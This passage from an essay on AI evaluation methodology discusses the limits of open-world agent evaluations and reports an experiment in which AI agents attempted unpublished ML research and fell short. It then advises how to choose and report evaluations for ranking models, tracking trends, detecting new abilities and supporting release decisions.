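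One objection to open-world evaluations is that their results do not repeat. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and say that these evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. The internet also changes, so an agent tested next year may find instructions that did not exist this year. And when people help the agent, readers have to rely on the experimenters' account of how much the help mattered.

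A single success is still evidence that something is possible, as long as the logs show that the agent did the work. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a better harness or a larger budget might have changed the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in the project's second experiment.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' own authors then reviewed the results. Submitting the work to a conference would have hidden its origin from the reviewers, but conference decisions are very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions.

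The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Based on the logs, the agents may have stopped too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both had spent less than half of their $3,000 when they finished. A report should therefore give the money spent as well as the limit, since a larger limit would not have helped agents that left most of the money unused.

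The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. But when the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared. With five runs in total, including two pilots, the failures are unlikely to have been bad luck, but the runs provide little evidence about other kinds of research or newer models.

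### Choosing by purpose

The choice is easier after writing down the claim that the result has to support. Most claims have one of four purposes:

- To rank models, use a fixed set on which the best models still fail a good share of the items, or the latest round of a renewed pool. Run every model with the same harness and budget, and compare them item by item. If the work has no right answer, use blind comparisons by people who can judge it, and calculate beforehand how many are needed to detect the smallest gap that matters. Unsolved problems and open-world evaluations give too few results to rank models.
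- To track a trend, choose something that can stay constant for several years and run older models on every new version. Task length is useful here as long as there are enough tasks longer than the best model's horizon. Plot the best score at a fixed cost next to the best score at any cost, because the two can grow at very different rates.
- To detect a new ability, use unsolved problems with a reliable verifier or an open-world evaluation, and give the model a generous budget and several attempts. One verified success settles whether the ability exists. Repeat the successful task to find out how reliable it is, and treat failure as provisional.
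- To support a release decision, choose the tests and the results that would stop the release before seeing any scores. Keep saturated tests to catch regressions. For a dangerous ability, underestimating the model is the more harmful error, so use the strongest harness available and at least the budget that a determined attacker could afford.

Release decisions often need a second measurement. OpenAI says in one of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, that its standard tests for forbidden content had become relatively saturated. It replaced them with a set built around cases that its existing models had handled badly. The new tests can still show improvement, but OpenAI warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. Estimating how often users will get a harmful answer requires a random sample of real conversations.

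An evaluation that has to serve two purposes usually serves one of them badly. For example, a pool that drops every item models can solve is good for finding new abilities, but its scores can't show a trend. It is often better to build two smaller evaluations, one for each purpose, than a single large one.

The records that make later linking possible, such as the exact model version, reasoning setting, harness and budget, also help a reader interpret the result today. The reader needs these facts as well:

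- What ability the evaluation is meant to measure, and what a success would and would not imply.
- The number of items and attempts, including failures, abandoned runs and any models or versions left out.
- What the model actually spent, and whether it knew its limit.
- The tools the model could use, including web access.
- When the items or their solutions became public, compared with the model's training cutoff.
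- Every point at which a person helped, and why.
- The margin of error, and whether it covers new items or only repeated attempts at the same ones.
- The highest score that the evaluation can reliably measure, and how close the best model came to it.
- Who ran the evaluation, who paid for it, and who could see the items beforehand.
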